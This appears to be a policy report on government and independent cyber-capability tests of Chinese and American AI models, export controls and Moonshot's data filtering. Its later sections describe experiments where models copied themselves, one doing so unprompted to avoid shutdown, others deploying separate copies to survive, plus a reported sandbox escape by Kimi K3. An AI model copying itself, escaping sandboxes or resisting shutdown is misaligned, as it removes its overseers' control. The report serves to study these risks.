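### One assessment, opposite readings

The assessment's layout helps explain the press coverage. The summary at the top states that K3 performs "significantly below" the newest American models, repeats this for each of the two tests, and gives the average of 17 steps. It doesn't mention that K3 completed the attack, a result reported in the second-to-last paragraph of the page. In its one-line description of the study, AISI says that K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability".

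Shen wrote that the research challenged "Washington's brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* went further, calling K3 "kind of 'meh'" after a week and judging that China's open models didn't yet seem capable of doing much damage. The columnist thought they might be in the future and that anyone could strip out their safeguards, but he favored preparing for this over a ban, which he thought would be impossible to enforce.

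The advice to prepare is sound, but "not much damage" seems to conflict with the institutes' conclusion. A small business with poor security is the kind of target they say K3 can attack, and the damage to that business could be severe. The columnist also wrote that K3 was far worse than the top models at finding vulnerabilities, but ExploitBench doesn't test that because it gives the model the vulnerability.

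Other writers led with the completed attack. TechInformed put it in the headline, then explained with some care that the attack had faced no defenders. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, warned that in four days anyone would be able to download an attack-capable model without working safeguards. The article is right about the timing and about how easily users can remove safeguards. It goes too far in saying that Moonshot designed K3 to help with exploits, since the institutes found only that the safeguards failed to prevent this help.

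The Decoder reported both the wide gap and the completed attack, but even its report changed the meaning of one of the institutes' sentences. The institutes had written that solving "The Last Ones" was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", while The Decoder wrote that only a small group of models can solve it. Both sentences are about the same five models, but The Decoder's wording makes K3's success sound like a rare feat rather than a sign that the skill is spreading.

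The Decoder also quoted AISI's warning that capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is the most important point about a model whose weights were due in four days, but it comes from AISI's July study of the older models. In the K3 assessment, the institutes give the planned release date but don't discuss what would change on that day.

American AI companies had also been making the argument about open weights. Three days before the assessment, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) used the line "The cyber-eschaton cometh" (an eschaton is the end of the world) to introduce AISI's finding that the gap was shrinking. After the weights came out, Clark's colleague at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, responded to an open letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that defended open models. According to Caixin Global, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but argued that open weights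 don't inherently make security easier. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones, while Nvidia gains when more people buy chips to run open models.

Huang's side also had new evidence. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month, and The Decoder noted that Hugging Face had used open-weight models to help fight them off.

### No sign of a warning

UK AISI and CAISI don't mention telling Moonshot or the Chinese government about their results before publication, or asking Moonshot to delay the weights. The reports by The Decoder and TechInformed don't mention it either, and no other public account of such contact is known, though it could have happened privately. If the institutes tested K3 through Moonshot's service, the company could in principle have noticed somebody attempting exploits for 41 browser flaws, but that wouldn't have revealed who was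 testing or how K3 compared with other models.

Park reports that Moonshot did not respond to questions about the evaluation. The byline looks automated, so the claim needs a better source before anyone concludes much from it.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes a week in which senior American officials publicly accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation and raised the possibility of sanctions. The article mentions the joint assessment in one sentence near the end. A request that week to delay publishing the weights could easily have looked like another attempt to hold back a competitor. The assessment's headline would have made the request harder to defend, because it is awkward to argue that a model is both far behind and too dangerous to release.

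In four days, Moonshot could have done little except delay the release. It couldn't have retrained a model of that size in that time, and downloaders could easily have removed any extra refusals. But a delay of a few weeks would have given companies time to fix known flaws before attackers could run K3 unsupervised. Asking a Chinese developer for this wasn't outlandish. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks the following month for a similar reason, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot said in October it had removed cyber-related training data from its next model.

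## What Beijing and Moonshot did after the Kimi K3 assessment

Chinese officials quickly answered American complaints of theft over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls, The Decoder reported. Other officials spoke of investigations and sanctions. None of this affects what someone can do with K3 after downloading it, since a copied model is as useful to an attacker as an original one.

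The Decoder argued that K3's cyber results supported the accusation of copying. This argument is weak, because a company with fewer chips or less interest in security work could produce a model with the same gap without copying anyone.

### The replies about distillation

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations against Moonshot. The ministry said that the United States had no evidence or legal basis and was applying a double standard because, "as we understand it", many American companies, which it did not name, had distilled Chinese models.

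The ministry also argued that Washington was ignoring how soon Chinese models now follow American ones, and that some Chinese models already had "world-leading capabilities". It cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It said China would take "all measures necessary" if the United States went ahead and harmed Chinese interests, but did not specify the measures. It ended by asking for more dialogue on AI. As CSET points out, the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is common in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the practice being common is not evidence for the denial.

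The dispute resumed in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly targeted. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that the agencies also described how the companies had routed their requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. She did not address the allegations against any particular company. The two presidents were due to discuss AI later that month, which gave both governments a reason to avoid a detailed argument.

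Neither ministry's reply addressed hacking. No Chinese official is known to have commented publicly on the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, including its conclusion that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks. The reasons may be fairly ordinary. The institutes hadn't accused anyone of wrongdoing, and their headline finding was that K3 was far behind American models. To rebut that, the Commerce Ministry would have had to argue that a Chinese model was better at cyberattacks than the Americans thought. And as far as is publicly known, nobody had given Beijing the findings or asked for a response.

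### Draft controls on hacking tools

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware (rewrite it, often so that security software no longer recognises it), according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It would also require exporters to get a licence for AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, which would be classed as restricted.

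The Commerce Ministry's explanation of the proposed AI export controls is the closest any Chinese official came to discussing the danger that the foreign institutes had been measuring. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson said that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. If "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it, the spokesperson said, they could threaten the security of China and of all humanity. But the article doesn't mention K3 or any foreign test.

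An export control would still allow Chinese companies to develop these tools and sell them at home. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at exploits would count as a hacking tool. If so, the ban or the licensing rule could apply to most of China's leading open-weight models. Otherwise, the two cyber items would apply to specialised software but not to the models that CAISI and UK AISI had tested.

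### Which models would need a licence

The ministries proposed separate rules for large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it;
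- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading level", meaning in the world's top ten on public evaluations of qualities such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size condition. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to meet the computing condition, and the largest had used about a fifth of the required amount. The top-ten condition is very loose, because the ministries don't say whose rankings count, and a model could apparently need a licence for ranking in the world's top ten on safety.

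The rules also cover training data, but two reports disagree about how. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that companies could not export the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data at all. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described such data as part of the test for whether a model is restricted.

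None of the three conditions measures hacking ability directly. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai delayed because of its hacking skill, is less than a sixth of the size limit. A model above that limit would need a licence even if it were trained mainly to write marketing copy. The thresholds fit well with ChinaTalk's view that the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property and that the cyber rules belong to a separate group concerned with state security.

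The Commerce Ministry said that technology already public through open-source releases would fall outside the draft controls, so they would not affect K3. For new open-source projects, it promised automatic licences, which exporters would get by registering. Yuyuantantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that access through an API or a website would also be exempt, even if a restricted model was behind it (quoted in The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026).

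The exemption for online services makes sense as a security measure, because the company can still monitor its users and cut them off. Automatic licences for open weights are harder to justify on security grounds. They would make it easy to publish a model for everyone, which nobody can undo, while a private sale of the same weights to one foreign company might need a full licence. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for technology that is already public gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

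### Registration and the first clearances

The ministries gave the public a month, until mid-November, to comment on the proposed bans and licences. But an interim rule took effect immediately, requiring anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies to register first until the revised catalogue comes into force. ChinaTalk found no similar interim scheme in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

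Within a week, Yuyuantantian announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. Bloomberg's report in The Business Times said they had won approval to deploy their models overseas. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, more exactly describes a registration, which in MiniMax's case covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

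Nothing in the accounts of the approval process indicates that officials checked the models for dangerous capabilities. The registration form covers the recipient, the intended use, the level of secrecy and other details of the export. Yuyuantantian presented the clearances as reassurance for business, saying that AI companies could keep selling as usual and that a predictable procedure would give foreign users confidence in Chinese models. It didn't name Moonshot among the companies that had registered.

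### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing training data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eight days after the ministries published their draft. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more post-training, the later stage of development in which a model practises particular skills. Most of that practice was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a good score.

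Moonshot had found cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks in its training material. It removed them from the text used in mid-training, an intermediate stage, and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

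Filtering is more promising for an open-weight model than training it to refuse, because a model that was never trained to build exploits should be worse at building them even after someone removes its refusals. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the new model presumably inherited whatever hacking ability K3 had. The filtering could limit what the extra training added, but it wouldn't remove that earlier ability.

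The table shows the cyber scores Moonshot published, in per cent. Most come from a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The unfiltered score comes from AsiaOne.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5 | – | – |
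| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

### What the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% shows

In the internal test, a model tries to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. Moonshot ran it on K3.1 Pro and on a similar version trained without the risk-reduction measures. Only Moonshot could make this comparison, because nobody else has the unfiltered version. It is much better evidence about the filtering than a comparison between K3.1 Pro and K3, which differ in many other ways.

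The result is still weak. The test is Moonshot's own and isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how hard or realistic the tasks are, and no independent body has verified the scores. The test also looks very small. After rounding, all four scores in that column fit a test of 21 tasks on which GLM-5.3 solved 12, K3.1 Pro 17, DeepSeek's model 18 and the unfiltered version 19. If that is right and each model took the test once, K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer tasks than the unfiltered version, a difference that could easily be chance.

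The drop, if real, is modest. The filtered model still solves about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered one solves, and Moonshot acknowledges that the filtered model outperforms its predecessor. Because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, it is hard to tell how much the two versions differ. ExploitBench or ExploitGym, where K3.1 Pro had more room to improve, would show the difference more clearly, but the published table has no unfiltered scores for either.

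K3.1 Pro's own ExploitBench score of 74.7% is worrying enough to outweigh the reassurance from the comparison. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 32.2% in July, so the new score would be more than double that after three months, and close to the July average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Some of the rise probably comes from the test set-up, because developers can choose settings that suit their own models. But K3.1 Pro scores 20 points above GLM-5.3 in the same table, so its gain over other open models may well be real.

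That shows how much Moonshot's promise still allows. If the "absolute frontier" means the best model of any kind, GPT-6 Astra sets it, and Moonshot can publish anything less capable. A release could be well behind that frontier and still give attackers the best hacking model they have ever been able to download. That limit also rises whenever an American company releases a stronger closed model. A promise not to advance the open-weight frontier would be much stricter, and K3.1 Pro might already have broken it.

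Moonshot also isn't known to have tested whether further training would restore the missing skill. An attacker could collect published exploits and solutions to old hacking competitions, then train K3.1 Pro on them. The general coding ability that Moonshot left in the model would probably help. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it. As with K3, the expense of working with such a large model offers some protection. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed.

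Moonshot justifies publishing anyway by arguing that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, so the filtering is a trade-off, because a model that is worse at finding flaws is also worse at helping people fix them.

### The weights come out

Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and IT之家 both reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, and IT之家 gave that day as the release date. Moonshot was therefore on time or a few hours late, depending on the time zone. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit in the draft controls, but the draft didn't stop the release. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the model before releasing it.

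Moonshot promised to release the weights eleven days after the online launch, the same gap as for K3. 天极网's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，蝉联全球最大开源模型*, a brief report on a Chinese technology site, says that Moonshot planned to finish a safety assessment before releasing the weights. The only result it mentions is the fall from 90.5% to 81%.

No foreign institute is known to have published a test of K3.1 Pro in those eleven days or in the weeks that followed. CAISI's successor had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from a new, harder simulated attack, but only for two OpenAI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI planned further tests on other companies' models. K3.1 Pro was therefore released with less outside scrutiny than K3 had received, although its reported ExploitBench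 score is more than twice K3's.

### Did the assessment cause any of this?

In July, the two institutes reported that K3's safeguards hadn't prevented exploit work. By the end of October, Beijing had proposed controls on hacking tools and Moonshot had filtered its training data. These steps don't necessarily mean the institutes' assessment was a success.

The dates mostly rule out the export controls being a response to the assessment. Yuyuantantian said the revisions had been in development since the first half of 2026, and Moonshot didn't launch K3 until 16 July. Officials could still have added the cyber items later, or made them stricter, because of the assessment, but there is no public evidence that they did.

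Beijing also had other reasons to act. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies in which China's strength gives it leverage over other countries. It also sees the new registration rules as a response to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots. China forced the companies to unwind that deal. An analyst quoted by KSL saw the draft as a reply to Western rules on technological sovereignty. China also had a recent American example to follow. In June, the US Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it later lifted. Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping had called for AI safeguards several times.

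The assessment is more likely to have influenced Moonshot. It concerned the company's flagship model, the South China Morning Post and others had covered it, and Moonshot was about to train that model much further. Moonshot also reported a score on ExploitBench, one of the two tests the institutes had used, but this is only weak evidence of a connection because Z.ai had reported its own ExploitBench results in August. Moonshot isn't known to have credited the assessment for its decision to filter the data.

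The published draft probably did not cause the filtering. Moonshot had to remove the data before training the model, and eight days is very little time for a training run covering hundreds of subjects. But Yuyuantantian said that officials had consulted companies while preparing the rules, so Moonshot may have known about them before the draft was published.

Moonshot also had commercial reasons for caution. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that Moonshot had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Already facing threats of American sanctions, Moonshot wouldn't want criminals to use its model in a major attack. Z.ai had set an example by delaying GLM-5.3, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, where Moonshot publishes its weights. Any of these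 could have led Moonshot to filter the data without a foreign assessment.

The assessment was therefore probably at most one of several influences on Moonshot, and it had little to do with the decision to revise the export catalogue. Knowing when Moonshot decided to remove the cyber data would help, because a decision made before 23 July couldn't have been a response to the published findings.

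## Chinese evaluators and American models

Chinese researchers have also tested American models. Their best-known result came in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, when four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, could copy themselves without human help.

### The Fudan replication study

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and read the results. At every step, the software prompted the model to explain the situation, list what was missing, plan three moves ahead and choose an action. The researchers told each model to create a running copy of itself on the same machine, then did not intervene.

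A run counted as a success if it produced an independent working copy that could do everything the original system could. Qwen managed this in nine of ten runs and Llama in five. Neither model ever refused. In three runs, Llama never worked out what copying itself involved. In one failed run, a system shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs over the same network port.

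With only ten runs, Llama's true success rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The small sample isn't the study's main weakness, though, because a single genuine success shows that a model can do the task.

The bigger problem is how much help the researchers gave the models. Each system started in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with enough computing power to run two copies. It didn't have to steal the weights, pay for computing, get past any security or hide. Both models were already free to download, so copying them gave attackers nothing new. People worry about replication mainly because a system might escape its operators' control, and this experiment tested only a small part of what that would take.

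Two more demonstrations had similar limits. In one, a system copied itself before being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and ordered the system to make a copy. In the other, they told a system to copy itself and pass the same instruction to the copy.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless warned that such systems could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". Their results fall far short of supporting that. The title is also misleading, because both models ranked well below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0, as they acknowledged. But they had a good reason to choose open-weight models. An agent that relies on o1 can copy its own software but not the model on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could disable both the original and the copy by switching off the model.

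### Later tests of replication

OpenAI and Google had tested for replication by dividing it into smaller tasks, and found that their models could do only a few of them. The Fudan study doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's view, since OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its o3-mini model in February 2025.

A month later, Pan, Dai and colleagues objected in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that the companies hadn't published enough about their agent software for anyone to repeat the tests. The researchers released their own software and reported results for 32 models from developers including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This time the system had to log in to a separate simulated machine, transfer its files, and install and start the copy. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose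 from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

The follow-up also described a more worrying case, in which a system doing an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. But the researchers had built that scenario to see whether this could happen, so it doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

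*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, later tested whether the two original models, which could replicate on request, could also use replication to survive. Each model ran an online service while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The researchers told the model to keep the service available but didn't tell it how. To succeed, it had to set up a new, separate deployment that the process wouldn't touch. Llama 3.1 70B never started a new copy. Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 80% of runs, but always inside the deployment that was being shut down, so neither model succeeded.

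Some of the other 19 model variants did better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, set up a separate deployment in 70% of runs, DeepSeek's V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. These models also had permission to start new copies, and their assigned job was to keep the service running.

METR's R1 evaluation included tasks related to replication and found no significant evidence of new autonomous abilities. UK AISI has measured broader skills that an escaping system would need, and reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. That makes the Fudan result look less surprising now, but it doesn't show that a model could finance, hide and maintain copies of itself on the open internet.

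By 2026, there had also been incidents outside these staged experiments. American AI agents had broken into outside systems, and NDTV's *Explained* reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed a UK AISI sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in August.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's first report on these risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), covered 18 models, of which nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. The seven risk areas were cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents.

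For every area except collusion, the laboratory sorted its results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A yellow line marks a plausible route to serious harm, and a model that crosses it needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and developers should stop developing or deploying a model that crosses it until they have reduced the risk. The laboratory decides a model's zone by considering where people would use it, who might misuse it and what it can do.

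No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to be sure. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were not.

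This approach addresses whether a model has become dangerous enough to require action, which CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 mostly leave open. The laboratory still sets the lines using its own judgment, but publishing them lets outsiders argue about whether a particular model has crossed one.

### American models in the 2026 tests

Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas in February 2026 and tested newer models, eight Chinese and five American. Their report's opening table no longer has a column for the zones. They conclude that current risks are "manageable" but ask for more rigorous and continuous monitoring.

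Their cyber test, PACEbench, contains 32 simulated targets. In 17, the model attacks a single known flaw. Seven contain several machines, and most of these seven include some machines with no flaw to exploit. Five require a chain of attacks, and three have a firewall that blocks suspicious web traffic. A model gets up to five attempts at each target. The table gives the scores in per cent. The single flaws and the firewalls each count for 20% of the total, and the other two categories count for 30% each.

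| Model | Country | Single flaw | Several machines | Chain of attacks | Firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 59 | 37 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 41 | 37 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 35 | 26 | 13.3 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 35 | 26 | 6.7 | 0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 41 | 21 | 6.7 | 0 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 47 | 16 | 6.7 | 0 | 16.1 |
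| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 35 | 5 | 0 | 33.3 | 15.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 29 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | China | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Grok-4 | US | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

No model completed the longest chain of attacks, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat from sophisticated autonomous cyberattacks remained low. That conclusion is now out of date because they stopped adding models at the end of January 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought the large jumps that UK AISI observed in April.

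The report is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table shows three models getting past one of them. Removing those successes would lower each of these models' totals by nearly seven points without changing the ranking. They also name Seed-OSS as the worst performer, although Kimi and Grok scored lower. Grok-4's single success in 32 looks odd for a leading model and could reflect refusals or a problem with the set-up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have drawn out everything the models could do.

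In another test, on user safety, they checked whether agents would adopt malicious tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All ten models they tested did so at least 82% of the time. After a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 95% to 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, whereas Kimi's stayed at 87%. All the Chinese models stayed at or above 60%, but so did the American model Grok-4.

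The laboratory would hardly have published those figures if it wanted to make American models look bad, but there are smaller reasons for suspicion. In their conclusion on replication, Liu and colleagues name the two Claude models as examples of successful escape but leave out DeepSeek V3, which succeeded more often than one of the Claude models. The laboratory also develops the InternLM models, and neither edition lists any of them among the models tested, while the Fudan follow-up included three.

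### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs a monitoring platform covering 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control over AI. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025.

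Concordia gives each model a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index. It also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these models are reasoning models, which scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

Over the year, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These percentages show the direction of change, but a 50% higher index doesn't mean a catastrophe is 50% more likely.

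OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved, except on loss of control. Grok, an American model, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in biology risk. On a test of 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

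Concordia describes itself as independent, but it works closely with people it might need to criticise. It helped Shanghai AI Lab write its risk framework, and it wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with three people from Z.ai. These ties could discourage harsh findings, but they also give Concordia an easy way to warn a Chinese developer privately, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have done.

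### Warnings from Chinese ministries

Official Chinese warnings about American AI in 2026 came from ministries rather than these research groups, and the first two mainly concerned data. In June, the Ministry of State Security warned developers about unofficial services that give people in China access to foreign models. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the warning raised fears of privacy breaches and illegal data trading.

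In July, China's industry ministry said that its cybersecurity platform had found a "security back-door" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Constantin (2026), in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, relays a CNBC report that the tool could send users' data to a remote server without their consent. The ministry named the affected versions and told users to uninstall or upgrade them. The advice to upgrade suggests that it considered later versions safe, so its warning was narrower than Constantin's statement that China had told companies to drop the tool. Anthropic didn't respond to CNBC's request for comment.

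The fault the ministry said it had found would have put the tool's own users at risk. The first official warning about what American models could do to others came in September, from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that such models could speed up the discovery of software flaws and the development of malware, but didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

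The coverage of Chen's essay mentions no Chinese test of either model. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so Chen may have relied on what Anthropic and Western testers had published. Like NIST's DeepSeek announcement, the essay covered both hacking and politics. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six main risks, including threats to China's political regime.

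NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the essay. Washington is not known to have replied publicly to Chen or to the Claude Code warning. American politicians were making similar complaints about Chinese models. In the week of the Claude Code warning, two House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models, and had written to Cursor and Airbnb.

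Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese officials had raised AI safety with American officials and companies in the weeks before the essay, and had also warned Washington against banning Chinese open-source models. The article doesn't say whether they discussed particular test results, so it isn't clear evidence that Beijing had notified Washington of a dangerous capability.

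### How the two countries' practices differ

In the United States and Britain, government institutes run the tests and publish the results. In China, the public side-by-side tests come from universities, laboratories and a social enterprise, while ministries issue warnings that contain little or no test data. A reader can check PACEbench's categories and scoring, but can check little in Chen's warning. However, a paper from Fudan is not a message from the Chinese government, so the American government has no obvious reason to answer it.

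The tone varies within each country. Pan and colleagues wrote about AI taking over, while Liu and colleagues wrote much more calmly. CAISI's measured language about DeepSeek appeared alongside Lutnick's boast that American AI dominates.

Chinese testers also have less access to the models that matter most. Nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude, so a Chinese evaluator normally has to test it through the online service with the filters on, which makes the results more likely to understate what the model can do. If the evaluator did find a serious problem, though, privately warning the American developer could do more good than a warning about published weights, because the company could still fix its service for everyone.

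### Are findings about both countries harder to dismiss?

Cisco was criticized for singling out a Chinese model when it tested R1. Testing both countries' models with the same method answers that complaint, but it isn't enough to remove suspicion. CAISI also tested American models and was still accused of protectionism.

Results that go against the evaluator's own country are more convincing. Concordia gave GPT and Claude the best safety record, and Liu and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini responded to a safety warning far better than any Chinese model. CAISI had also found that leading American models resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's. When evaluators in both countries reach similar conclusions with different tests, it is hard to attribute the result to rivalry. But the agreement is incomplete, because it mostly concerns safeguards and user safety, and because Grok did badly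 in several of the Chinese tests.

There is very little evidence that governments respond differently to such findings. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have changed a policy because of Shanghai AI Lab's or Concordia's results. Chinese and foreign researchers do work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its contributors, and its secretariat was at UK AISI. In November 2026, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent also contributed. It calls for coordinated model evaluations whose evidence other countries can compare and review. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing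 near misses.

Both reports show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a description of the risks. Neither report describes a joint test of a named model by the American and Chinese governments. Either government would find such a test much harder to dismiss.

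## Warnings to a rival in other fields: terrorism, software flaws and disease

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have warned Beijing about a Chinese model, but governments have long had to decide whether to warn rivals about other dangers. The United States has written rules for when its intelligence agencies learn of a planned attack in another country.

### The American duty to warn

American agencies began to put more emphasis on sharing information about such threats after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans, according to Newsday (2024). In July 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, made the practice formal policy in Intelligence Community Directive 191. An agency with "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible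 for protecting them, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*. The victim doesn't have to be American, and the target can be a building.

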